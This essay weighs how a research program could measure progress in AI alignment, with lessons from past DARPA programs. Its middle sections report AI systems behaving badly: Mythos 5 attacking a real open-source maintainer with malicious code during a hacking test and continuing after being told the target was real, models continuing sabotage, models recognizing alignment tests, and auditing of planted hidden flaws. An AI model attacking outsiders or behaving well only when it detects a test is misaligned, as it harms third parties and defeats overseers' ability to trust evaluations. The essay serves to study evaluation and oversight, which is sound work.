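The argument about foresight is harder to dismiss, and it matters more for an ARPA program, whose exams are set in advance, than for a blog post about research habits. If alignment needs something like Darwin's theory, a program thesis would probably aim at the wrong thing, as one about the aether would have. Ngo agrees that some people should do engineering, such as improving cybersecurity, but warns that they won't get far without a scientific foundation. Another commenter replied that alignment is mainly an engineering goal, a view close to that of people who cite the Apollo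 program. Nobody in the exchange could say how far engineering alone would get.

Marks also claims less for the metric than the title suggests. In Marks's view, the win rate has "the right shape" for a measure of progress, but it needs more and better test models, which will have to change as AI changes.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

As with IFP's sleeper agents, the flaws planted in auditing games may not resemble natural ones, a doubt Marks shares. If all the evidence comes from planted flaws, researchers could end up with methods that work well on test models but much less well on the models people use.

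Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model narrowly on one behavior changes a small, readable part of its internal activity. A flaw that emerges gradually over the whole of training could be more spread out, and so harder to find than one trained in deliberately.

Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who commented on the proposal, points out that clever questioning works very well on today's models because they are bad at keeping secrets. He does not expect it to work on the systems that worry him most. The AuditBench results are consistent with his concern, since the three best tools are all forms of clever questioning and tools that look inside the model did worse. A manager who followed the win rate would move money away from tools that look inside the model, even though they might be needed later.

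Another commenter would hesitate to trust a new model even if the audit caught planted flaws every time. A system that works against its auditors will exploit whatever they fail to look for, and a perfect score on flaws that people thought to plant is little evidence of what the auditors would miss.

Fabien Roger puts less weight on the win rate than Marks does. Roger expects a given method to score near 0 or near 100 percent on a given test model, so moving an average from 50 to 60 percent means little. Roger thinks the valuable work is building models that defeat every existing method and then finding a method that beats them. Some of the AuditBench results fit this all-or-nothing pattern. One of the models is skeptical of AI regulation, but only when a specific law comes up. Plain chat exposed it in 1 of 16 attempts, and two of the helper tools did so in 15. If Roger is right, a manager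 should pay some teams to plant flaws that existing methods can't find and others to find them, and count how many formerly undetectable flaws the program can now detect. IFP wants a similar setup, with red and blue teams, for hidden triggers.

Marks suggests auditing models whose natural flaws were discovered after release, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered its users. This would be a fairer test, but it would include only flaws that somebody noticed, and a recent auditing agent's training data may well describe them.

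### Safety scores that follow general ability

A model's safety score can rise for reasons unrelated to safety research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined many models' results on ordinary ability tests into a single number for general capability, then checked how closely each safety benchmark correlated with it. Many correlated strongly, including well-known tests of truthfulness and moral judgment. A company could therefore present a larger model as a safer one without having done any safety work. Scores on some other benchmarks, such as tests for dangerous knowledge, got worse as models became more capable.

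Those models are long out of date, but a manager can still use the check by asking for a gain at equal capability. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* uses roughly this check in its study of AI agents and ten alignment failures. The agents had to improve several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general capability, so greater capability can't explain the improvement. Anthropic adds that even these tests are only proxies for real-world misalignment.

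The win rate could have the same problem. Sheshadri and colleagues used one auditor throughout, so the differences in their results come from the tools. A performer who could swap in a stronger auditor might raise the win rate without any new ideas about auditing. That would be fine for a company that just wants to find flaws, but it wouldn't help a manager decide which tools deserve another year of funding.

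More capable models can also behave worse. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), GPT-5.5 never tried to attack an outsider with malicious code, but its successor GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 7 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent. These figures are hard to interpret, because a model's behavior may depend on whether it thinks the situation is real.

### Models that notice the test

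DARPA argues in its guide for AI Forge teams that results from today's static benchmarks do not credibly predict how AI agents will perform in the real world. The benchmarks leave out much of the complexity of real operations, and a capable agent can game them once it learns that it is being tested. DARPA wants tests that disrupt the agent's surroundings and record what it does, and ways to estimate the risk of rare catastrophes as well as average performance. Developing these methods is one of the program's research challenges, so AI Forge is asking its teams to invent the kind of test that a classic DARPA program would need before it started.

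UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) covers the attack on an open-source project that Dunton reported. The attack happened in July 2026, after the institute gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and left the internet connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs. Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that the people it was attacking were simulated.

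*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the episode with simulated services. The researchers stopped it just before the attack, edited the summary that the model used to keep track of its work, and let it continue. The edits, up to 16 of them, suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked directly, Mythos 5 would then usually say that an attack was out of bounds and would hurt someone, so it would have passed an exam made up of questions about right and wrong. It still attacked in every run. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

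The same researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. Neither clean record is very reassuring. GPT-5.5's written reasoning mainly cited practical obstacles to an attack, so it might well attack where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. But the newer Anthropic models, including Opus 5.5, recognized far more often that they were in an alignment test, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the lower attack rates to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or test awareness explains the improvement in Anthropic's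 own models.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 percent of its runs that the results it received were fabricated, and it might behave better if it believed real people were involved. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend counting such attacks as important evidence, because Mythos 5 also called its targets simulated when they were real. That seems right, and it means a program manager should give more weight to a failed test than to a passed one.

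Nobody has a dependable way to measure test awareness. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of its runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards about the purpose of the exercise, it answered correctly 45 percent of the time. Disguising tests better does help, and for their study of coding assistants, Souly and colleagues built a setting whose records none of their models could reliably tell from real use. Later in 2026, UK AISI tested newer models by starting them partway through an act of sabotage. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7 percent of the time and Opus 4.7 never did, but the institute urged caution about these results too, because test awareness is rising.

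### What a clean record can show

Suppose that tests are perfect copies of real use and that a model can't recognize them. A manager still has to decide how many to demand. If a model fails in a share p of cases, and the tests are independent of one another, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The manager wants the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. By the usual standard, that is the p at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

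p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Zero failures in 300 tests therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 percent.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 (Dalrymple's sample limit for harm) | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

A limit of one failure in a million is reasonable for something with so many users, since a model that handled a billion requests a day would still fail a thousand times daily. But if each test is a long task that costs $10 to run, three million tests cost $30 million, slightly more than ARPA-E spent on the whole GRIDS program. A single failure raises the number of tests needed to about 4.7 million. The testing would also reject some good models. A model that failed once in ten million cases, and so was ten times safer than the limit, would have about a 26 percent chance of failing at least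 once in three million tests. Strictly, the count also has to start again whenever the developer updates the model.

By the same reasoning, a small audit can establish little. The audit that Treutlein and colleagues tested caught all three saboteurs, but an audit that catches only 37 percent of saboteurs would still catch all three one time in twenty. By the same standard, a result of no false alarms on two harmless models is compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 78 percent.

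This arithmetic assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Running the same 100 scenarios repeatedly mostly shows how a model behaves in those scenarios. If a particular phrase triggers hidden behavior and none of the three million tests contains that phrase, passing them all is no evidence that the trigger is absent.

Test awareness does more damage. Say that a model recognizes a share r of its tests and behaves perfectly in all of those. Only the other n × (1 − r) tests carry any information, so the limit becomes

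p ≈ 3 ÷ (n × (1 − r))

If the model recognizes 90 percent of its tests as tests, ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes 30 million tests. If it recognizes all of them, no number of tests is enough. The program manager doesn't know what share the model recognizes, and two estimates for Mythos 5 were 2 percent and 45 percent.

Milestones that require a model to pass every test are therefore feasible for common failures. A performer could show that a model flatters its users in fewer than 1 percent of ordinary conversations by running a few hundred well-disguised tests without seeing any flattery. For rare catastrophes, a manager would do better to pay hostile testers to search for failures, since even one real failure is informative however they find it. But if they find none, no formula can convert that result into a probability of failure.

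### Which alignment work a manager can judge

Some alignment research is much easier to judge than the rest. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* separates empirical from conceptual research by how people can check the results. Experiments can test empirical research, but people have to judge conceptual research by argument because neither experiments nor formal proofs help much. Einstein's relativity was a huge conceptual leap, but it would not count as conceptual research in this sense because other physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions.

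Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment work is comparable to biology or computer science, where people have a decent record of telling good results from bad. The rest looks more like philosophy or forecasting the future, and there the record is worse. Most kinds of work contain some of both:

| Kind of work | What a reviewer can check | What takes argument |
|---|---|---|
| Proving that software meets a specification | The proof | Whether the specification and the assumptions are right |
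| Containing a model that nobody trusts | Whether hostile testers can make it do harm | Whether a more capable model could do what they could not |
| Reducing a known, common failure | Scores on unseen, disguised tests at equal capability | Whether the tests stand for real use |
| Building auditing tools | Win rate and false alarms on sealed models | Whether natural flaws resemble planted ones |
| Ruling out rare or hidden misbehavior | Failures that somebody finds | What it means when nobody finds any |
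| Working out how far more capable systems might fail | Very little | Nearly everything |

Marks makes a similar point about the second row. Researchers who work on containment, which the field calls AI control, can already describe their job as preventing a scheming AI from causing harm in standard test settings.

A manager could write numerical milestones for the first four rows today, and they would be about as strict as many of ARPA-E's. The problems are in the right-hand column. One critic of Carlsmith's distinction argues that deciding whether an experiment measures what it is meant to measure is itself conceptual work, and that ordinary science constantly depends on it. Reviewers can usually confirm a flaw once someone points it out, but they can't confirm that a study has none. A program that funded only what it could score would still need people to work out whether planted flaws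 resemble natural ones, and it would have no milestone for paying them. It could set aside part of its budget for that work and let the manager judge it, as Dalrymple planned to do with the mathematicians in Safeguarded AI.

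## How DARPA set goals for speech recognition and machine intelligence

DARPA has funded research on loosely defined abilities before. In the 1970s and 1980s it paid for work on computers that could understand speech and machines that could see, plan and reason, and each time somebody had to decide what would count as success. The Speech Understanding Research program began with a numerical specification. Later speech programs gave every team the same test, and Strategic Computing used a schedule of demonstrations. Critics doubted that anyone in these fields could tell progress from activity, as critics of alignment research do today.

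### Speech Understanding Research and Harpy

In 1971 a group of scientists recommended a five-year program to build a computer system that understood connected speech, whole sentences spoken without pauses between words. Although researchers had almost no experience with such systems, the group wrote a specification for one. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Raj Reddy compares the specification with the results of Harpy, one of the systems his team built at Carnegie Mellon University.

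| | Goal set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | Many | Five, three of them men |
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Language | A restricted grammar for one narrow task | Requests for documents, with about 33 possible next words on average |
| Sentences misunderstood | Under 10% | 5% |
| Computing per second of speech | About 300 million instructions | 28 million instructions |

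Harpy met the specification and exceeded parts of it. Reddy calls the program one of the few cases in AI where a five-year prediction came true on time and within budget. Yet DARPA stopped funding speech recognition in 1976 because the field did not seem to be making adequate progress, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002). George Heilmeier was director at the time, and DARPA was scrutinizing the usefulness of all its AI research.

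The technical details explain how both judgments could be reasonable. Harpy knew 1,011 words, but its grammar allowed only about 33 of them, on average, at any point in a sentence, and it could not handle requests phrased outside that grammar. Each speaker first had to record 20 to 30 sentences so that the researchers could tune the system to their voice. In a separate test on strings of digits, errors rose from 2 percent to 7 percent when the researchers used one set of sound patterns for all speakers, and to as much as 11 percent over the telephone. Another Carnegie Mellon system, Hearsay-II, misunderstood 16 percent of sentences with Harpy's grammar and 26 percent with a more complex one. Harpy also cost about $5 per sentence to run.

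The scientists had good reason to set easy conditions in 1971, since a harder target would probably have been hopeless. But people wanted a machine they could just talk to, and none of the numbers in the specification measured how far Harpy was from that. A more useful specification might have required teams to measure how quickly errors grew as the grammar loosened or new speakers were added.

The contest also favored a system, Harpy, that dropped an idea later systems relied on. In 1974 the Carnegie Mellon group had demonstrated Dragon, which treated speech as a chain of states with a probability for each step between them. Dragon was more accurate than the system before it but five to ten times slower. Harpy kept Dragon's network of possible sentences, dropped the probabilities and searched only the most promising paths. In the 1980s researchers went back to probabilities, and models much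 like Dragon's became the basis of speech recognition. The program did pay for Dragon, though. Reddy credits the team's success to building several "throw-away" systems and learning from each. A strict manager might have cut those systems as failures.

An alignment program could easily produce a system that, like Harpy, meets its target but has serious limits. Win rates on AuditBench depend heavily on the choice of test models, so a performer who negotiated easy ones could reach a high win rate without getting any closer to auditing a real model. Anybody could discover Harpy's limits in a few minutes by saying something off the script, because speakers know what they said and can tell when the system gets it wrong. A team that has met an alignment milestone has no such quick way to find out what its method misses.

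### Charles Wayne's common test

In 1969, John Pierce of Bell Labs had already criticized speech research more harshly than DARPA did, in a letter to the journal of the Acoustical Society of America titled "Whither Speech Recognition?" According to Furui's (2015) summary in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, Pierce argued that people hear very little of what others say and supply the rest from memory. On a noisy train, native English speakers can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. Pierce concluded that a general speech recognizer would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language, which nobody was close to building. He thought researchers were spending a lot of money on elaborate systems and learning nothing solid from them, and he called the work "an experience, not an experiment". Bell Labs halted its speech research for several years.

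The linguist Mark Liberman holds Pierce's criticism largely responsible for a gap in US funding for speech recognition and machine translation that lasted from about 1975 to 1986. He credits Charles Wayne, a DARPA program manager, with ending it. (Others date DARPA's return to 1984.) Wayne's answer to Pierce was to make every team take the same test and have somebody else mark it. A typical round went roughly like this:

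1. DARPA and the researchers chose a task, such as recognizing spoken questions about naval ships from a vocabulary of 1,000 words.
2. An organization outside the competing teams recorded many speakers, and transcribers wrote down every word.
3. All the teams received the same recordings and transcripts for building and practicing with their systems.
4. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, held back some recordings. At test time it sent out the sound without the transcripts.
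5. Each team ran its system and sent in the output by a deadline.
6. NIST scored all the outputs with the same rule.
7. The teams met to compare scores and explain their methods. Once a task had become too easy, DARPA moved on to a harder one.

The rule in step 6 was the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ number of words actually spoken

If someone says "show the ships in port today" and the system writes "show ships in the port Tuesday", it has left out one "the", added another and replaced "today" with "Tuesday". Three errors in six spoken words give a word error rate of 50 percent. The measure counts all three equally, though only "Tuesday" would mislead anybody. *Implications of an Early Experiment in Speech Understanding* (1989), from Bell Labs, distinguishes transcription, which turns speech into text without regard for meaning, from understanding,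 which means doing what the speaker asked. The word error rate measures transcription, so it was a visibly incomplete proxy for understanding.

Researchers disliked the system at first. One complaint was that it felt like first grade, with constant testing and somebody telling you exactly what to do. But a team with the shared recordings and the scoring rule could test itself, and people who had objected to two official tests a year were soon running their own every hour. Some groups took part without any DARPA money because they wanted the data and the company of other researchers. The tests also gave funders a chart that showed whether errors were falling.

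Error rates did fall. In 1987 Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Sphinx, which Reddy (1989), in *Speech Research at Carnegie Mellon*, describes as the first system to recognize continuous speech accurately from a large vocabulary and any speaker. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* puts Carnegie Mellon's accuracy that year at over 90 percent on 1,000 words, at the speed of normal speech. By the mid-1990s the best systems got about 4 percent of words wrong on the naval task, but DARPA had already moved on to other kinds of speech. The chart in *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark* runs from reading aloud with a 1,000-word vocabulary, through vocabularies of 5,000 and 20,000 words, to spontaneous speech, telephone conversations and news broadcasts. Each new kind of speech brought new difficulties. On telephone conversations in the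 mid-1990s, good systems still got about 43 percent of words wrong, while human listeners got about 4 percent wrong. In the field, systems typically made two to four times as many errors as in the evaluations.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the test. Carnegie Mellon had been working on recognition for any speaker since 1980, so a method that DARPA adopted around 1986 can't explain much of Sphinx's success. Roland and Shiman trace the revival to 1978 and 1979, when researchers at Carnegie Mellon and MIT found that the sounds of speech were much easier to analyze than people had believed. Computers were also getting faster and cheaper. In the 1980s researchers began to count which words tend to follow which, so that a system that had recognized "turn" would interpret an ambiguous next sound as "right" rather than "write". These counts gave the machine a crude version of the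 memory that Pierce said listeners rely on, but nothing like a native speaker's intelligence.

The field had matured while DARPA was paying for little of it, which is some support for postponing an alignment program, but waiting would not have produced the test. Somebody had to pay for the recordings and transcripts and find an examiner whom all the teams trusted. A single laboratory had little reason to do this for its rivals, but a program manager did have a reason. Azoulay and colleagues treat quantifiable goals as something a field should have before an ARPA program begins, whereas Wayne's program supplied much of the measurement itself. It is the best evidence from DARPA's early efforts that a program can do this.

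Several of its parts would carry over to alignment. A manager could commission models with planted flaws, give some to every team, and have an outside body keep the rest secret and use them in an auditing game twice a year. Step 2 is the hard part to copy. Two people who listen to a recording will mostly agree on what the speaker said, but nobody can write an equally reliable transcript of what a frontier model is trying to do. The examiner would therefore have correct answers only for the planted flaws.

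A speech recognizer also can't detect that NIST is testing it and perform better only during the test. Its developers might tune it too closely to the practice recordings, but testing it on new recordings would reveal that. New questions are not enough to test a model that can recognize tests. Testing such a model every hour could also make Karnofsky's Lance Armstrong problem worse, because some of the changes that raise its score might only make it better at recognizing tests.

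### Strategic Computing

In October 1983, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* announced a much more ambitious program to create a new generation of computers for critical problems in defense. The goal was machine intelligence, by which DARPA meant computers that could see, hear, speak and reason. The Strategic Computing program ran until 1993, and DARPA's accounts put total spending at $1,000,417,775.68.

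The founders of DARPA's Strategic Computing program disagreed about how to set goals. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to fund chips, new computer designs and AI software together and see what they made possible. He thought research was too unpredictable for anyone to name the final products in advance. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, thought Congress would never pay for a "technology base" and insisted on products with deadlines. He also expected work on those products to drive the research. Cooper largely got his way, and the published plan centered on three applications: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a planning system for naval commanders.

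The plan set firm numerical targets for some technologies. Speech systems were to handle 10,000 words. Expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, were to hold 30,000 rules and apply 12,000 a second. Machine intelligence itself had no numerical target, so the applications served as tests of it. To set the schedule for the vehicle, DARPA's Clinton Kelly asked vision researchers what they could achieve by when, and then "sort of added twenty percent". The researchers protested, and Kelly settled for a schedule that they still considered too hard, although he thought it was too easy.

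The aerospace company Martin Marietta built the Autonomous Land Vehicle, a white eight-wheeled box the size of a small truck that steered by camera. The competition for contracts did not always reward technical ideas. In *Three Anecdotes from the DARPA Autonomous Land Vehicle Project*, Dan Shapiro remembers joining one team at the last minute to improve its 300-page proposal, which covered the problem, the company and the management plan but included no technical approach.

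The vehicle passed its main demonstrations:

| Date | What DARPA required | What the vehicle did |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | Follow a kilometer of paved road, steering by sight at least 75% of the way | Covered 1,016 meters in about 18 minutes, 870 of them by sight |
| November 1985 | Reach 10 km/h, take a sharp curve, turn around and return, all by sight | Passed |
| November 1987 | Average 10 km/h, reach 20 km/h and avoid obstacles | Averaged 14 km/h, reached 20 km/h and steered around plastic trash cans |

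ARPA-E would have rated this project green. But a panel of DARPA officials and researchers visited the site the day after the 1987 demonstration, and on its advice DARPA dropped the remaining milestones. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon, praised the engineers but called the project "too much demo-driven". He said they spent much of their effort looking for existing techniques that would get them through the next demonstration, when they were supposed to be combining the new research that DARPA was funding elsewhere.

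Roland and Shiman show how this happened. DARPA made a late decision to hold a demonstration in May 1985, six months before the one originally planned as the first, so Martin Marietta bought parts it knew would work. The road was then much harder for the vehicle to detect than anyone had expected. Shadows, dirt on the pavement, and low autumn sun glittering on pebbles in the tarmac all interfered with its vision system, and the engineers needed different software for different conditions. One program ran quickly because it assumed perfectly flat ground, but it failed on hills. Another contractor's obstacle-avoidance program was so specialized that its makers could not test it in a parking lot. The team ran more than 400 tests in the two months before one demonstration. University researchers were supposed to try out their own ideas on the vehicle too, but it was seldom free, and a risky experiment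 could have led to a public failure.

DARPA canceled the vehicle in April 1988, after spending over $13 million on the first phase. The Army had never shown much interest in it. One officer complained that the vehicle was an easy target because it was huge, slow and painted white.

Carnegie Mellon had meanwhile built its own vehicle, Navlab, with money from the same program. Navlab had no public schedule. It began at a "slow shuffle" of ten centimeters a second, and its researchers sought out bad light and rough ground. A successor drove at up to 62 miles per hour on the highway using neural networks, a method that Strategic Computing had discounted. Comparing the two vehicles doesn't isolate the effect of demonstrations, because Navlab's researchers had several more years and better computers, and the later program that paid for the faster vehicle also used demonstrations. That later program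 had the Army's backing from the start, so the original trouble may have come partly from the lack of a customer.

The Air Force was eager to have the pilot's assistant and planned much of the work. DARPA awarded $8.8 million to McDonnell Aircraft and $13.2 million to Lockheed, and each company agreed to cover half the development costs. In March 1988, Lockheed's system dealt with a stuck fuel valve in a simulated flight, drew up a new mission plan and advised the pilot on evasive action. It needed 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flight. Good Science Project does not count this as a delay, because the planners had correctly expected faster computers by the early 1990s. A second demonstration in November 1989 also went well, but the Air Force never got a finished assistant. Parts of the work went into later systems.

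The naval planning project did better, producing two planning systems that the Navy used. Its developers put a test system in a room near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters, fed it the same data that commanders were receiving and revised it in response to officers' complaints. Speech recognition exceeded the numerical targets in the 1983 plan, while computer vision and general-purpose expert systems fell well short of theirs.

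Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing failed at machine intelligence because its parts were never integrated. Cooper had scheduled applications that depended on inventions nobody had yet made. If the inventions were sure to arrive on time, the research was hardly ambitious, and if they weren't, the engineers had to plan around them with existing technology. In the vehicle's case, they write, the application "stifled" the technology it was meant to advance. SNU Biointelligence Lab's *DARPA's Strategic Computing Program* (2012), a set of lecture notes on the work of AI historian Nils Nilsson, reports that he reached a similar view. It describes the atmosphere that invention needs as "not conducive to tightly programmed milestone demonstrations". Roland and Shiman still think DARPA probably spent the money as well as any government research program does. Their account is independent,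 since DARPA commissioned it but later withdrew the funding, though it is incomplete because they never got full access to DARPA's records.

The success in speech suggests that their criticism applies to some milestones more than others. Speech researchers worked in the same program under the same kind of deadlines and beat their targets. They had statistical methods that were ready to improve, and a score they could use to check whether each change had helped. The vehicle's engineers had to get a whole machine around a particular track on a particular day, and they could learn little from passing about how it would do on another road.

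AI Forge risks the same problem because its one-year projects also end in a demonstration. A team that has to show a well-behaved AI agent on a fixed date will be tempted to choose familiar methods and rehearse the tasks, as Martin Marietta did. The result may also be harder to judge. When Martin Marietta's vehicle mistook a shadow for the edge of the road, everyone present could see it go wrong, and the engineers knew exactly how much their choice of track improved its performance. An agent that behaved well only while people were watching could fool both the audience and its own developers.

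## Recent programs on explanation, judgment and hidden faults

Between 2017 and 2022, DARPA and IARPA started four programs whose goals are much harder to observe than a vehicle's progress along a road. They dealt with whether people understand a machine's decisions (Explainable AI), whether a machine's judgment resembles that of people they trust (In the Moment), whether published research is credible (SCORE), and whether somebody has hidden a fault in a model (TrojAI). None of these had a ready measure, so each program had to pay to develop one.

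### Explainable AI

DARPA conceived its Explainable AI program in 2015 and ran the research from 2017 to 2021. The program aimed to help users understand, trust and effectively manage AI systems (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). Gunning's 2016 briefing for applicants, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, split the work into building systems that explain themselves and developing a psychological model of explanation. His 2017 program update, which has the same title, listed questions that users have about an AI system, including why it did something, when it fails and how to correct an error. Gunning and Aha wanted users to trust the systems "appropriately" (*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*). That goal is stricter than trust alone because it requires people to trust a system less when it is about to be wrong.

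Explanations can't be scored against an answer key, so the researchers tested whether users who were given explanations understood the system better, trusted it more and did a task better with its help. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a long literature review for the program, has a chapter and an appendix on running such tests.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes the main study by the team behind a system called CAMEL. Participants played a small custom version of the strategy game StarCraft II. The researchers recorded how well people played and what they believed about their AI helpers when they played alone, with the AI before any explanation, and with the AI after an explanation. The AI was useful in some situations and weak in others, so players who understood the difference could rely on it selectively, and their results would improve.

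The participants started with "impressively wrong mental models" of the AI, and better mental models led to better teamwork. This is decent evidence that understanding the AI matters, since it connects what people believed with what they achieved. It is weaker evidence about explanations in general, because the team tested its own explanations in a game that gave players a strong reason to use them.

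Measures of trust or satisfaction can fail to show whether an explanation is true. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) used an AI assistant that taught people chess concepts, and found that most explanations increase satisfaction regardless of their quality or correctness. Suppose, as an illustration, that an AI makes 100 recommendations, 80 of them right. With one style of explanation, a user accepts 95 recommendations, including 18 of the 20 wrong ones. With another, the user accepts 78, including 3 wrong ones. The first style would score higher on a trust survey, although the second prevents far more mistakes. If a model might mislead people deliberately, its developers should worry most about explanations in the first style.

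The program's way of testing has become common, with mixed results. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) reviewed 97 papers from the previous five years that tested explanations on people. The studies measured trust, understanding, usability and how well people and AI performed together. But they used hardly any insights from cognitive or social science, even though DARPA's program had produced a review of that literature. Shymanski and colleagues complain that most studies still just survey users with and without the new explanation. In 2026 DARPA listed reliable automatic explanations among its challenges for AI Forge, so it evidently considers the problem open.

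### In the Moment

Matt Turek, a co-author of the Explainable AI retrospective, became the program manager of In the Moment, which DARPA announced in 2022. The program is about decisions on which experts disagree, such as which wounded soldier to treat first. Turek said in the announcement that the usual methods of evaluating AI won't work for such decisions, because those methods require people to agree on the right outcome (DARPA, 2022).

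The program therefore tests whether an algorithm decides as a particular trusted person would. Researchers rate that person on a few attributes, set the algorithm to match, and calculate an alignment score from how closely the algorithm's decisions agree with the person's. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) presents the score as a way to establish appropriate trust, by which the program means willingness to delegate a decision.

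*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, describes four of the attributes: how inclined someone is to favor patients who are not to blame for the situation, favor members of their own unit, protect their own safety, and leave current patients to look for others. *ALIGN* (2025), a later tool that uses the program's triage scenarios, includes a case in which a thief is more seriously injured than another patient. An ordinary language model treats the thief first for that reason. A user can also tell the model to weigh moral desert heavily, which is a reason to treat the other patient.

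DARPA split the work among several teams. According to DARPA (2023), Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology would characterize the human decision-makers, while Kitware and Parallax would build the algorithms. A separate evaluation team, led by Jennifer McVay of the contractor CACI, recruited 75 military medical staff, mostly combat medics, and assessed their attributes. It then showed them decisions from three algorithms: one set to resemble them, one set to differ from them, and an ordinary one. The participants rated how much they trusted each.

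The aligned algorithms matched their targets better than the ordinary one on all four attributes. Among the 64 participants in the analysis, people trusted an algorithm more when its decisions were closer to their own, but the correlation was only about 0.22, which means alignment accounted for roughly 5 percent of the variation in trust. But when participants had to choose which algorithm to delegate to, they picked the aligned one over the ordinary one 85 percent of the time. The two results are compatible because people differ in how generously they rate anything, and a forced choice removes that difference.

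The score measures how much an algorithm resembles someone, whether or not that person's priorities are good. A medic who puts their own unit first will tend to trust an algorithm that does the same, and the two will look well aligned with each other. The score could also miss an algorithm that agrees with a medic in the test scenarios but disagrees elsewhere. McVay and colleagues found that people's attribute scores predicted what they did in a freer virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which they treated patients, but the algorithms would need a similar check.

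The program's first phase is over. In 2023 DARPA planned a second phase on mass-casualty triage, but Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) reports that it is about cybersecurity. The change will show whether the method transfers to another field, but it will also make the two phases harder to compare. Other researchers have begun using the material. *ALIGN* uses scenarios from the triage dataset in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), and *DecisionFlow* (2025) tests another decision method on six similar attributes. The program also funded *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025), which applies the idea to civilian decisions.

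### SCORE

The US military uses social and behavioral research in its planning, but many published findings fail when researchers repeat the study. The New York Times (2026) reports that researchers in one project repeated 100 psychology studies and confirmed 39 percent of them. It also reports that Dr. Russell of DARPA wondered whether AI could predict which studies to trust. In 2019, DARPA began the Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE) program. In the call for proposals, quoted in Social Science Space (2019), DARPA asked for automated confidence scores at least as reliable as the best methods that use human experts.

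Unlike the other programs, SCORE had a slow but real test, because researchers can ask the same question with new data and see whether the result holds. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes how 865 researchers did this. The Center, a nonprofit, sampled claims from 3,900 papers and coordinated the replications. Two other teams collected human forecasts. One ran markets in which people traded on whether a claim would replicate; *Replication Markets* (2020) describes its plans. The other, repliCATS, had small groups discuss each claim and combined their estimates. Three more teams built automated systems.

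*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. Of those claims, 151 replicated, or 55 percent. Counted by paper, the rate was 49 percent.

The human forecasters did fairly well. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares their forecasts with 37 of the replications using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen claim that replicated had received a higher score than a randomly chosen claim that did not. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and both teams got 0.76. The markets classified 73 percent of the claims correctly and repliCATS 68 percent, a difference of about two claims. Wintle, Smith and colleagues had earlier reported 84 percent for group predictions in a smaller study.

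The automated systems failed at the program's central goal. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, explain that the teams had few replication outcomes to work with and designed the systems to predict the experts' judgments. The systems' scores modestly resembled those judgments but could not separate claims that replicated from claims that did not. Alignment researchers have a similar worry about chatbots that learn to write answers graders like. In SCORE, researchers could detect the failure because the replication results did not depend on the experts' judgments.

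Replication was itself a rather loose proxy for credibility. Researchers can reasonably define a successful replication in several ways, and the replicability paper reports that 13 definitions gave success rates from 28.6 to 74.8 percent. SCORE also had at least five analysts reanalyze the original data from each of 100 papers. They reached the same conclusion 74 percent of the time, but got nearly the same numerical result only 34 percent of the time. A paper's performance on one kind of check was only weakly related to its performance on another. A manager who based a milestone on one of these measures could have passed or failed the same research, depending on the measure chosen.

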